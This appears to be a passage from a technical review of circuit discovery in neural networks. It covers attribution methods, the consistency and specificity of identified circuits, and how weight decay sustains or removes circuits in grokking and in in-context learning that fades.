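*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduced the main alternative, relevance patching (RelP). It keeps the product in EAP's formula but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation. That method works backwards from the output score, dividing it among the components of each earlier layer according to their contributions. It treats some quantities as constants, including the attention weights and the scaling factor in normalisation, which makes the result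 less noisy than an ordinary gradient. Like EAP, RelP takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the estimates with real patching on 100 pairs of IOI sentences. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.956 for RelP and 0.006 for attribution patching with ordinary gradients. The comparison did not include EAP-IG. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) applied both methods to six tasks in five models, with whole components and single MLP neurons as units. The scores from the two methods agreed only weakly.

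### Learned features as units

Heads and MLP blocks are convenient units, but each does many unrelated things. Single neurons often do too, such as the one in InceptionV1 that responds to both cats and cars. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, instead uses learned features as units. The method trains a second network, a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the original model's MLP blocks. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A penalty during training keeps most features inactive at any moment, which tends to make them easier to interpret. The transcoders for Anthropic's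 Claude 3.5 Haiku had up to 30 million features.

A model with these features in place of its MLP blocks only approximates the original. For a smaller 18-layer model, the version using the best transcoder predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers had excluded prompts on which the original was wrong or very confident.

To study one prompt, they therefore add the remaining errors back in as extra nodes. They also fix the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values they had on that prompt. The outputs then match exactly, and the total input to each feature is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes. The contribution from feature s to feature t is

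A = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

These contributions are the edges of an attribution graph, which can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes while keeping 80% of the behaviour the graph explains.

In one example, the 18-layer model correctly completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph showed paths from *Digital*, *Analytics* and *Group* to features for their first letters, and from there to a feature that promotes "DAG". Since the replacement model could produce the right token by a different mechanism than the original, Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graph by changing features in the original model. Later features generally responded as the graph predicted, with some deviations.

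An attribution graph holds attention patterns fixed, so it shows what information a head moves but not why the head attends where it does. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads work mainly by changing where the name movers attend, so the graph would leave out one of the circuit's most important steps.

Anthropic has since released open-source tools for making these graphs. The software library *circuit-tracer* calculates the direct effects between features and lets users change a feature to see how the output responds. Neuronpedia, an interpretability website, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI. In 2026, however, Li and Subramani reported preliminary results in which circuits made of features were neither consistent across examples of a task nor specific to that task.

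### Splitting up the weights

Training changes weights, while transcoder features are fitted to activations. A method that divides up the weights themselves would therefore be closer to what persists or disappears during training. Attribution-based parameter decomposition, which *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduces, tries to write all the weights θ of a trained network as a sum:

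θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each part is a set of weights that can span several layers. Ideally, the network would need only a few parts for any one input, and each part would be simple.

The method uses gradients to estimate how much each part matters for a given input. It then keeps only the k most important parts and adjusts the decomposition so that these alone reproduce the original network's output. A penalty also favours parts that involve few layers and whose matrices have low rank, meaning that they use few independent directions.

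Stochastic parameter decomposition, which Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey introduced later in 2025, splits each weight matrix into very simple pieces and learns how much each piece matters for each input. It then weakens the supposedly unimportant pieces by random amounts, which should barely change the output.

The latest step is *adversarial* parameter decomposition, which *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies to a language model. In its attention layers, the pieces of weight had specific, interpretable roles but typically spanned several heads. If the same is true of GPT-2 small, the classes of heads in the IOI circuit may only roughly match the parts that perform the computation.

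### Training networks with few connections

Researchers can train a network to be less tangled from the start, rather than untangle it after training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, did this at OpenAI with small transformers that predict Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about 1 in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models.

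This procedure gives existing connections an advantage. A weight set to zero has to outgrow the smallest surviving weight in its matrix within a single step, or it goes back to zero. Some connections in these models may therefore persist partly because they were already there, so it is risky to generalize from these models to persistence in ordinary networks.

Each node in the circuit is a single neuron, an attention channel (one number in the vectors that a head works with), or a point where a component reads from or writes to one channel of the residual stream. Each edge is a single nonzero weight. For each of 20 simple tasks, the researchers trained an on-off switch for every node, using an objective that rewarded good performance and a small circuit. They held switched-off nodes at their average activation.

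At the same pretraining loss, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models. One sparse circuit determines whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark, using 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first layer, one neuron detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second's to the end of the string. The model still performed well when only the circuit's nodes were active, but its performance collapsed when only those nodes were ablated.

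Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues inferred that a very long list would dilute the average and cause errors. They confirmed this and found that dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as equally capable dense ones, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the efficiency of dense models. To partly work around this, they trained sparse models alongside a dense one, with learned "bridges" that translate between the activations of the two. When they changed the feature for quotation marks in a sparse model and passed the change across a bridge, the dense model became much more likely to use the other type of quotation mark. They call these results preliminary.

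*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the approach to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be explained individually, unlike those in dense models.

### One checkpoint at a time

All these methods start from the weights at one checkpoint and identify which parts matter for the model's output. This includes EAP-IG, which uses gradients of a task score with respect to activations, whereas training uses the gradient of the training loss with respect to the weights. A high EAP-IG score for an edge means that corrupting the edge would change the answer, but it doesn't show whether training would rebuild the edge if someone removed it.

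If two training runs reach the same weights, any of the methods would find the same IOI circuit in both models, even if the data in one run contains no more sentences that require choosing between two names from then on. The circuit would then be loss-supported only in the other run.

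## How reliable the identified circuits are

To tell whether a circuit has survived a stretch of training, researchers have to look for it at two checkpoints and compare the results. This only works if the method finds the same circuit each time it is run on an unchanged network and if that circuit is specific to the behaviour being studied, and recent tests cast doubt on both conditions.

### Consistency and specificity

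Li and Subramani examined circuits in five models with roughly 2.6 to 4 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B, the instruction-tuned versions of both, and Qwen3 4B. They used six tasks: indirect object identification (IOI), two-digit addition, Boolean logic, a multiple-choice task about the colours of objects, and the Easy and Challenge sets of ARC, a collection of multiple-choice science questions.

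For each of 1,000 examples per task, they scored every unit with EAP-IG and kept the top 10%. The task circuit consists of the units that appear in at least half of these example circuits. They did this with whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) as units, then with single MLP neurons, and repeated both with RelP. On 200 other examples, they set the circuit's outputs to zero and measured the model's accuracy. Their main measures are:

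- *Reuse*, the average share of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task circuit.
- *Necessity*, which compares ablating the circuit with ablating a random set of units from outside it. The random set has the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP blocks, because removing any large part of a model does some damage. Necessity is the accuracy left after the random ablation minus the accuracy left after ablating the circuit, divided by the model's normal accuracy.
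- The *specificity gap*, which is how far a task's accuracy falls when its own circuit is ablated, minus the average fall when the circuits of the other five tasks are ablated.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Neurons, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 3.9% | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| Mean specificity gap (percentage points) | 0.7 | 29.4 | 5.4 | 26.8 |

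A reuse of 88.6% means that the component circuit is stable and describes most individual examples well, not just their average. But the circuit isn't specific to the task, because ablating another task's circuit does almost as much damage as ablating the task's own, with a gap of only 0.7 points.

Neurons show the reverse. Only 3.9% of a typical example's circuit recurs across the task. This is still more than chance, since a neuron picked at random 10% of the time would almost never appear in half of 1,000 examples. The few neurons that recur matter much more to their own task than to others. The neuron circuit is therefore specific to its task, but it leaves out most of the neurons the model uses on any given example.

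Component circuits have low specificity partly because they are large. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks, so the top 10% is about 24 components, and nearly all of those EAP-IG selects are MLP blocks. A circuit that contains almost every MLP block can hardly be specific to one task, and in the Gemma models the circuits for Boolean logic and IOI are identical. With only the top 1% of components, the addition circuit was specific in most models. Circuit size also undermines the necessity control, which requires a matching set of components from outside the circuit. Gemma 2 2B's addition circuit contains 24 of the 26 MLP blocks, so only two are left to draw from.

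Li and Subramani measure overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in either. Component circuits found by EAP-IG and RelP for the same task have an average index of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. If each circuit had 24 components, these values would correspond to about 9 and 17 shared components. Changing the method therefore changes the circuit more than changing the task does, so the list of components depends on the method as well as the network.

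The addition circuit is a partial exception to the lack of specificity. When Li and Subramani ablated only the components it did not share with another task's circuit, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25%. By contrast, ablating the neuron circuit for IOI left accuracy unchanged.

Li and Subramani's overall verdict on learned features as an alternative to heads and neurons was negative, but their detailed results for Gemma 2 2B are more favourable. In that model, feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and used a tenth as many units. Their mean reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neuron circuits and over 90% for component circuits.

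The feature circuit for IOI also shows that a circuit shared across examples can miss features that affect the answer. Ablating the 256 features that recurred in at least half of the examples left accuracy at 100%. Ablating the top 10% of each example's own features lowered the log-probability of the right name by 12 to 20, making the name at least 160,000 times less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that determine the name differ from example to example.

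### Different circuits within one task

A task such as addition may be too broad to have a single circuit. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, compares subtasks without choosing a cut-off for which edges to keep. Sun scores each edge by the average change in performance when it is ablated, and calls the full list of scores a soft circuit. Sun then ranks the edges by score in each subtask and calculates the correlation between the rankings for each pair of subtasks. A model is circuit-stable on a task if the average correlation between subtasks stays above a chosen threshold for every way of dividing the task that the researcher considers.

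Sun applied this method to Gemma 2 2B on additions of numbers with one to eight digits, treating each of the 64 pairs of lengths as a subtask. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the soft circuits formed about five families, including one for numbers of equal length, one for sums with a longer first number and one for sums with a longer second number. The model was generally more accurate when the first number was longer, and swapping the numbers could change its accuracy by more than 20 percentage points.

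Gemma therefore seems to handle the two orders differently, but the number of families depends on the threshold. At a threshold of 0.4 there was only one family, and near 1 every subtask had its own. We can conclude only that some subtasks rely on more similar sets of edges than others, not that the model contains five addition circuits.

Adding parentheses to a Boolean expression whose only operator is *not* never changes the answer, yet it changed the soft circuit of phi-1.5, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and lowered its accuracy by 40%. When the expression also contains *and*, parentheses can change the answer. A different circuit isn't necessarily a bad sign in that case, because a model that evaluates both versions correctly may need to process them differently.

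The circuit identified for a task can also depend on how the prompt is worded. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) identified a circuit separately for each of 1,000 prompts about subject-verb agreement, where the model must, for example, follow "The book on the table" with a singular verb. In GPT-2 small, the prompt templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. They also found that circuits depended on the template for IOI and for a task about choosing a larger number, in both GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

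Wu and colleagues argue that the network itself uses different circuits for different templates, and that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find because the number of possible templates is unlimited. They also suggest that the model has redundant algorithms. That suggestion is less well supported, because different edges can carry out the same algorithm, as Sun acknowledges about soft circuits.

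They also tested whether training networks with few connections solves the problem, using OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers. In sparser models, the circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did the circuits for different tasks, and for one of the two tasks tested the increase was comparable. Sparsity may therefore have made the models reuse the same neurons for several purposes rather than merge the circuits for different templates into one.

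### Variation that comes from the method

The identified circuit can also change when researchers change only the sample of prompts. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) traces this to several stages of the procedure. Importance scores vary from one input to the next, even if researchers measure them by exact intervention instead of estimating them with gradients. Averaging over a limited sample leaves some of this variation, and the final cut-off for including edges then amplifies it. If a circuit is limited to 200 edges, a tiny change in score can replace the 200th edge with the 201st. Exact measurements were feasible only for GPT-2 small on two tasks, so the evidence for larger models relies on estimates.

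Wu and colleagues' conductance-based edge attribution patching (CEAP) avoids part of the noise. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by an average gradient, while CEAP multiplies each small change by the gradient at that point and adds up the results. Suppose an activation first rises by 0.2 where the gradient is 5, then by 1.8 where the gradient is 0. CEAP gives 0.2 × 5 = 1, which is the activation's actual effect on the output. EAP-IG, using one gradient from each stretch, gives 2 × 2.5 = 5.

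Wu and colleagues compared circuits found from four separate samples of 1,000 prompts, using four models and three tasks. The circuits found by CEAP overlapped across samples at least as much as those found by EAP-IG, and were not noticeably less faithful. Since each comparison used the same model, the improvement shows that some of the instability under EAP-IG came from the method.

Faithfulness scores can also mislead when researchers calculate them for single prompts. If switching from the corrupted to the clean sentence changes the full model's output by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the circuit is off by only 0.2, but its faithfulness is 0.21/0.01 = 21 instead of the ideal 1. Wu and colleagues found that extreme scores usually came from dividing by a very small number rather than from a circuit that had missed something important.

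*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) is the largest test of how analytic choices affect the results. It searched for the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small under 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published software. The settings included the discovery objective, the kind of ablation, the corrupted sentences and the performance measure. Fewer than half of the combinations (7,561) yielded a circuit, and the median pair of circuits shared 4% of their edges.

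That figure exaggerates the disagreement because the circuits differed greatly in size. About a third had 10 edges, and more than a quarter had 10,000. Even if a 10-edge circuit lies entirely inside a 10,000-edge one, their Jaccard index is only 0.1%. Mahale made a fairer comparison between circuits of equal size, based on whether each lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers. Pairs disagreed 27% of the time, compared with 38% for random circuits of the same sizes. Circuit discovery therefore recovers some real information about the network, but not enough to show reliably even roughly where a circuit lies.

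One defence is that the circuits differ only on the surface, but this can't be assumed. According to Mahale, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found that structurally different circuits can implement the same computation. Mahale therefore checked whether the circuits gave right answers on the same examples, and they agreed barely more often than chance would predict. The smallest circuits were right only 51% of the time, so they may not deserve to be called circuits, but agreement stayed close to chance at larger sizes, where accuracy reached 95%. Mahale's study is a single-author preprint on one model and one task, so it doesn't refute the defence in general.

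### Several correct circuits in one network

Better measurement would not help if a network contains many circuits that meet the definition equally well. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search almost exhaustively. One network had two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output, and had learned XOR, a logical function that is true when exactly one of its inputs is true.

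In one study, researchers ran every possible subnetwork of a neural network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these, they listed the ways to interpret its neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations. This produced 45,543 interpretations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

A network can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is true but not both, or by checking separately for "A but not B" and "B but not A". The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as each algorithm predicted. They found such groups for both.

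When the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but using more than four gates didn't clearly reduce it further. A language model has to perform far more tasks with its weights, which might reduce the number of alternative interpretations, but nobody can list all the circuits in a language model to check.

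The toy networks make the problem look worse in one respect, because XOR has only four input combinations and a subnetwork counted as a circuit if it gave the right answers to all four. Méloux and colleagues suggest that stricter criteria might help, such as requiring a causal justification for leaving out the remaining components. They also point out that people who only want to predict or control a model may not need a unique explanation.

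Tracking a circuit through training is harder. If a network contains 85 perfect circuits and a search finds one at the first checkpoint and another at the second, the first circuit will appear to have been replaced even if no weight has changed.

### Controls for learned features

Features have a similar problem because a second network has to learn them. A sparse autoencoder, for example, learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers often judge whether the features are meaningful using automated scores, such as how well a short description written by a language model predicts when a feature is active.

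One control is to train a sparse autoencoder on a transformer with random weights. If the resulting features get high interpretability scores, those scores can't reflect anything the transformer learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that trained and random transformers get similar scores. Even a random network transforms its input systematically, so some of its features may follow patterns in the text. An interpretable feature is therefore not enough to show that a trained circuit exists.

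The features an autoencoder learns also depend on the random seed that sets its starting weights, as another 2025 paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, shows. If researchers train one autoencoder on an early checkpoint and another on a later one, some features will appear or vanish only because the autoencoders differ. Researchers can estimate how much of the change this explains by training two autoencoders with different seeds on the same checkpoint.

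### What survives the criticism

The strongest evidence for circuits still comes from removing them. In Li and Subramani's experiments, ablating a task circuit usually hurt accuracy more than ablating a matched random set of components. The main results also held when the researchers replaced activations with their averages instead of zeros. Self-repair can distort ablation results, but it would usually make a circuit look less important than it is. A causal effect shows that the model relies on a set of components, but not that the set is unique or serves only one task.

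Algorithms may also be more stable than the components that carry them out, both during training, as Tigges and colleagues found, and across separately trained models. Overlap between the components used for two tasks is weak evidence on its own that the tasks share an algorithm, although researchers have taken it as a sign of one. Li and Subramani cite earlier work in which the attention heads GPT-2 Medium used for IOI and for a task about coloured objects overlapped by 78%, but they found that component circuits overlapped even for unrelated tasks, such as addition and science questions.

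A lack of specificity isn't necessarily a flaw. Training may favour general-purpose components that many tasks use, in which case the shared components are worth studying in their own right. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six task circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. The lack of specificity may also come from the choice of unit, because heads and MLP blocks do many jobs at once, while individual neurons may each do too little. If the real components are parts of the weights that span several heads, neither kind of unit would separate them cleanly. That hypothesis is reasonable, but it hasn't yet led to a unit that is both consistent across examples and specific to a task.

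### Separating the network from the method

A change in a measured circuit can come from the network or from the method, so any claim about stability needs a control for the method. The simplest control is to repeat the search at a single checkpoint with new prompts from the same templates. Suppose two searches at step 50,000 find circuits with a Jaccard index of 0.7. If the circuit found at step 100,000 also has an index of about 0.7 with each of them, there is no evidence that the circuit has changed. If the index falls to 0.3, the circuit has probably changed, provided the settings were the same throughout.

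Apparent stability also needs a control. If EAP-IG selects nearly all of Gemma's MLP blocks at every checkpoint, the circuit will look permanent even if the model's handling of the task changes. Comparing it with the circuits for other tasks would expose this, because those would look just as permanent. If the components change, ablating the old and new ones at both checkpoints can help show whether the function has moved or the method has only selected another of several circuits present at both checkpoints.

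## Circuits that the loss keeps in place

During training, a weight w stops moving when the push from its loss gradient g cancels out the shrinkage from weight decay:

−g = λw

With a weight decay coefficient of λ = 0.1, a weight of 0.5 stays constant only if increasing it would lower the loss at a rate of 0.05 per unit. If the loss would fall more slowly than that, the weight shrinks.

AdamW, a common version of Adam, divides a weight's average gradient by the gradient's typical size. Its "decoupled" weight decay shrinks the weight directly, without this rescaling. A weight of 0.05 therefore holds steady against decay if its average gradient is only about 0.5% of the typical size, so a circuit that helps slightly but consistently can last. *Deep Learning and Precipitation Reactions*, an informal forum post about how circuits form, describes a clean-up stage in which weight decay removes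 features that don't help prediction enough to withstand it.

### How long an unsupported circuit lasts

Suppose a model has a circuit for choosing between two names, the circuit's weights affect nothing else, and the training data stops including sentences that require this choice. The gradient on those weights is then zero, so only weight decay changes them. With a learning rate of η = 0.0003 and a weight decay coefficient of λ = 0.1, each weight shrinks by 0.003% per step and halves in about 23,100 steps. A signal that passes through two such weights in a row is proportional to their product, which halves in about 11,550 steps. After 143,000 steps, the length of a Pythia training run, about 1.4% of each weight and 0.02% of the product would be left.

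Real circuits may fade faster or more slowly. Many training runs gradually lower the learning rate, which slows the decay. If the circuit makes predictions worse, the gradient helps remove it. If its heads also serve other tasks, those tasks may keep some of the weights in place. Without weight decay, the unused circuit would stay unchanged.

### Grokking

Unsupported weights play a large part in grokking, a delayed jump from memorising the training examples to generalising. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied grokking in a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113. The answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 55 + 71 gives 13. They trained the model on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, using all of these examples at every step. The model soon answered every training example correctly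 but did badly on the other pairs. Its accuracy on those rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 steps.

Nanda and colleagues worked out how the finished model does the addition. It treats numbers as angles on a circle, where a full turn leads back to the start, just as 113 counts as 0:

1. The embedding turns the inputs a and b into the sines and cosines of wa and wb. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k sets the frequency.
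2. The attention heads and the MLP block combine these using trigonometric identities, such as cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output layer gives each possible answer c a logit based on cos(w(a + b − c)), added up over several frequencies.

The cosine is 1 for the right answer. With a single frequency, it would be 0.998 for two wrong answers, making them hard to tell apart from the right one. The model used five frequencies, whose waves reinforce each other at the right answer and tend to cancel elsewhere. Ablating any of the five in the output raised the loss considerably, while removing all the other frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. This is unusually strong evidence for a circuit, although *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) notes that transformers can also learn a different algorithm, known as "Pizza", for the same task.

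Nanda and colleagues defined two progress measures to follow the circuit through training. *Restricted loss* is the loss with only the five key frequencies kept in the output, so it falls as the generalising circuit improves. *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training data with those five removed, and it rises as the model relies more on them and less on memorisation.

| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Progress measures |
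|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | High | Excluded loss falls, restricted loss stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Still high | Excluded loss rises, restricted loss starts to fall |
| Clean-up | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Excluded loss levels off, restricted loss keeps falling |

The generalising circuit therefore formed well before the jump in accuracy. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this work, "noise" from the memorising solution had been spoiling the circuit's answers on unseen pairs. The sum of the squared weights fell sharply during clean-up, as expected if weight decay was removing the memorised solution. The learning rate was 0.001 and the decay coefficient 1, so a weight that the loss did not maintain would halve in about 693 steps and shrink to 1% of its original size over the 4,600 epochs of clean-up. None of the models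 grokked without weight decay or some other form of regularisation (methods that discourage complicated solutions).

These measures work only in hindsight because, as Barez and colleagues note, researchers typically derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints.

### Why the generalising circuit wins

Both circuits answer the training examples correctly, so accuracy alone can't explain why one replaces the other. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, argue that the generalising circuit is more efficient, meaning it produces equally large logits with smaller weights.

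Even when every answer is right, larger logits lower the training loss by making the model more confident, so the gradient keeps pushing the weights up while weight decay pulls them down. The memorising and generalising circuits add to the same logits. As the generalising circuit grows, less loss remains, and the gradient that supports the memorising circuit weakens. The memorising circuit needs larger weights for the same effect, so it loses more to decay.

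This produces a delay only if the efficient circuit is also slower to learn. Varma and colleagues showed this in a simulation where gradient descent adjusted the strengths of two fixed lookup tables, one generalising and one memorising. When the generalising table was more efficient but slower to learn, it began to grow noticeably around step 2,500 and then replaced the memorising one. When both tables learned at the same speed, there was no delay, and when the generalising table was less efficient, it never grew.

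Which circuit is more efficient depends on the amount of training data. A memorising circuit has to store every new example, while a circuit that can add needs no change. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that logits of a certain size require a sum of squared weights of 600 in the generalising circuit, and of 0.5 per training example in the memorising circuit. The two sums are equal at 1,200 examples, and with more data the generalising circuit is more efficient. Varma and colleagues call this crossover the critical dataset size.

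They tested the idea by training networks that contained essentially one kind of circuit. Random labels forced a network to memorise, while large datasets produced networks that relied almost entirely on the trigonometric algorithm. As predicted, memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits when there was more data, and generalising networks did not. Efficiency also varied a lot between random seeds, probably because many different circuits can carry out the same algorithm. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) found that larger models had a lower critical dataset size.

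### Ungrokking

If weight decay keeps the generalising circuit only because it needs smaller weights than memorising the training data, then removing enough of that data should remove the circuit. Varma and colleagues predicted this effect, which they call ungrokking, before testing for it. They trained networks on all 12,769 pairs until the networks generalised perfectly, then continued training on small subsets, including sets of 390 to 1,494 pairs. When the subset was below a certain size, accuracy on the omitted pairs fell to nearly zero, while accuracy on the training pairs stayed at 100%. They found the same effect in many other arithmetic and algebraic tasks.

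The generalising circuit made no mistakes on the smaller dataset, which contained no new examples. It disappeared because memorising could now give the same answers with smaller weights. The strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the dataset size at which this happened. That also fits this explanation, since stronger decay increases the penalty on both circuits without changing which one needs smaller weights.

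The loss keeps the circuit in place here only if we count the penalty on large weights as part of the loss, as Varma and colleagues do. Prediction error alone would not explain why the circuit disappeared.

A network can keep a generalising circuit on less data than a new network needs to learn one, but this does not show that the circuit can persist without support from the loss. A network trained from scratch on about 2,000 pairs reached 70% accuracy on unseen pairs, whereas networks that already had the circuit kept the same accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. In a related test, Varma and colleagues found that networks that started with the circuit always ended up with lower training loss than those trained from scratch. The circuit was still the better solution, and the new networks had failed to find one as good. Because the outcome depends on how the network starts, Varma and colleagues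 call the critical dataset size "an oversimplified concept".

### What later work changed

Recent theory shows that a delay doesn't require two competing circuits. *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that grokking occurs in ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of the inputs while penalising large weights. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) summarises the reasoning behind a proof of this kind: some parts of the weights affect predictions on new examples but not the training loss, and only weight decay removes them.

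A model with two weights can get better at a new example without forming a new circuit. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and a target of 1. If w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0.8, the model fits this example perfectly, but on a new example with x₁ = x₂ = 1 and the same target, it outputs 1.8 instead of 1. The loss gradient on w₂ is always zero because x₂ is zero in training, so only weight decay changes w₂. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.01, w₂ halves every 693 steps, while the gradient holds w₁ at about 0.99. The model therefore slowly gets better at the new example. In the modular addition network, by contrast, we know that a circuit formed because the progress measures tracked it.

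The role of weight decay has also become less clear. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which networks grokked modular addition without weight decay, and the overall size of their weights increased as they began to generalise. Varma and colleagues had already acknowledged that grokking can happen without weight decay. They suggested that gradient descent itself may favour efficient circuits, which is possible, but they did not test it. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) notes that recent surveys favour several coexisting mechanisms over a single explanation.

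Generalisation can collapse while the training data stays the same, which is harder for the efficiency account to explain. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) calls this anti-grokking and reports it after about 10 million steps without weight decay. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) describes such an experiment by Prakash and Martin, who trained a small network on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. After the network had grokked, its accuracy on new images collapsed, but its training accuracy remained perfect. Varma and colleagues' account relies on weight decay, so it does not cover this case.

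Anti-grokking suggests that a generalising circuit can disappear even when no data has been removed and there is no weight decay. It doesn't show that circuits can survive without support. The training loss only measures performance on the training examples, so many solutions may have almost the same loss, and a network can move from one that generalises to one that doesn't.

### In-context learning that fades

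In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from examples in its input without changing its weights. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* that this ability can appear during training and then fade, even though it still solves the training task.

Researchers trained 12-layer transformers on sequences of eight handwritten characters with labels, followed by a ninth character for the model to label. Three of the eight always belonged to the same class as the ninth, so the model could copy their label. Each class also kept the same label throughout training, so the model could also memorise the labels in its weights. To test for in-context learning, the researchers gave classes new labels that were valid only within one sequence.

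Accuracy on this test rose and then slowly declined over as many as 50 million training steps, while the training loss kept falling. An earlier study with the same setup stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) has since reported the same rise and fall with similar data.

One possible reason is that copying is slightly less precise. Attention always leaves a little weight on the wrong positions, so memorised labels may allow a slightly lower loss even when both strategies give the right answer. Singh and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis, but they had better evidence that the two strategies compete. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, stopped the decline at least for as long as they trained, although too strong a penalty brought it back. Applying it only to the MLP blocks also helped,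 but applying it only to the attention layers didn't. Since MLP blocks often store memorised information, weight decay probably helped by weakening memorisation.

In-context learning is the more general strategy here, so its decline is like grokking in reverse. Varma and colleagues suggest that circuit efficiency explains both the decline and grokking. With enough data and some weight decay, memorising thousands of labels incurs a larger weight penalty than copying from the context.

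### Rivals that share parts

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025), Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues looked at which parts of the network change. They used a transformer with two attention layers and no MLP blocks, and sequences of two labelled characters followed by one to label. The model eventually used a hybrid strategy, in which it memorised each class's label but could use that label only if it appeared somewhere in the sequence, even next to the wrong character.

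Both strategies used the same second-layer heads. During in-context learning, these heads acted as induction heads, like those in the IOI circuit, and worked with previous-token heads in the first layer. Later, the first-layer heads attended mainly to the current token, but the second layer copied labels much as before.

The researchers confirmed this by combining the final weights for the second layer and output with the first layer and embedding from earlier checkpoints. The combined models reproduced the earlier behaviour almost exactly, except in the first stage of training. When the researchers froze the first layer and embedding at one checkpoint, the model's behaviour mostly stopped changing from then on. It would therefore be misleading to keep calling the second-layer heads "induction heads", because only part of the in-context learning circuit had survived.

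The competing strategies also supported each other. Networks learned very slowly from scratch on data that only in-context learning could solve, but quickly when they were given the second layer of a network that had learned the hybrid strategy. So in-context learning appeared early because part of what it needed was also useful for the hybrid strategy.

Singh and colleagues summarise these interactions in a small mathematical model, which in simplified notation is:

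L = (E₁ + μ) × E₂ + α‖a‖²‖d‖²

E₁ and E₂ are the errors of the in-context and hybrid strategies. The vector a represents the part that only in-context learning uses, and d represents the part that only the hybrid uses. The strategies share two other vectors. The last term raises the loss when a and d are both nonzero. The vector d is longer than a and takes more time to learn, so in-context learning develops first. But if μ is greater than zero, reducing E₁ to zero still leaves μE₂, and gradient descent can lower the loss further by developing the hybrid. Once E₂ reaches zero, only the last term remains, and it pushes a towards zero.

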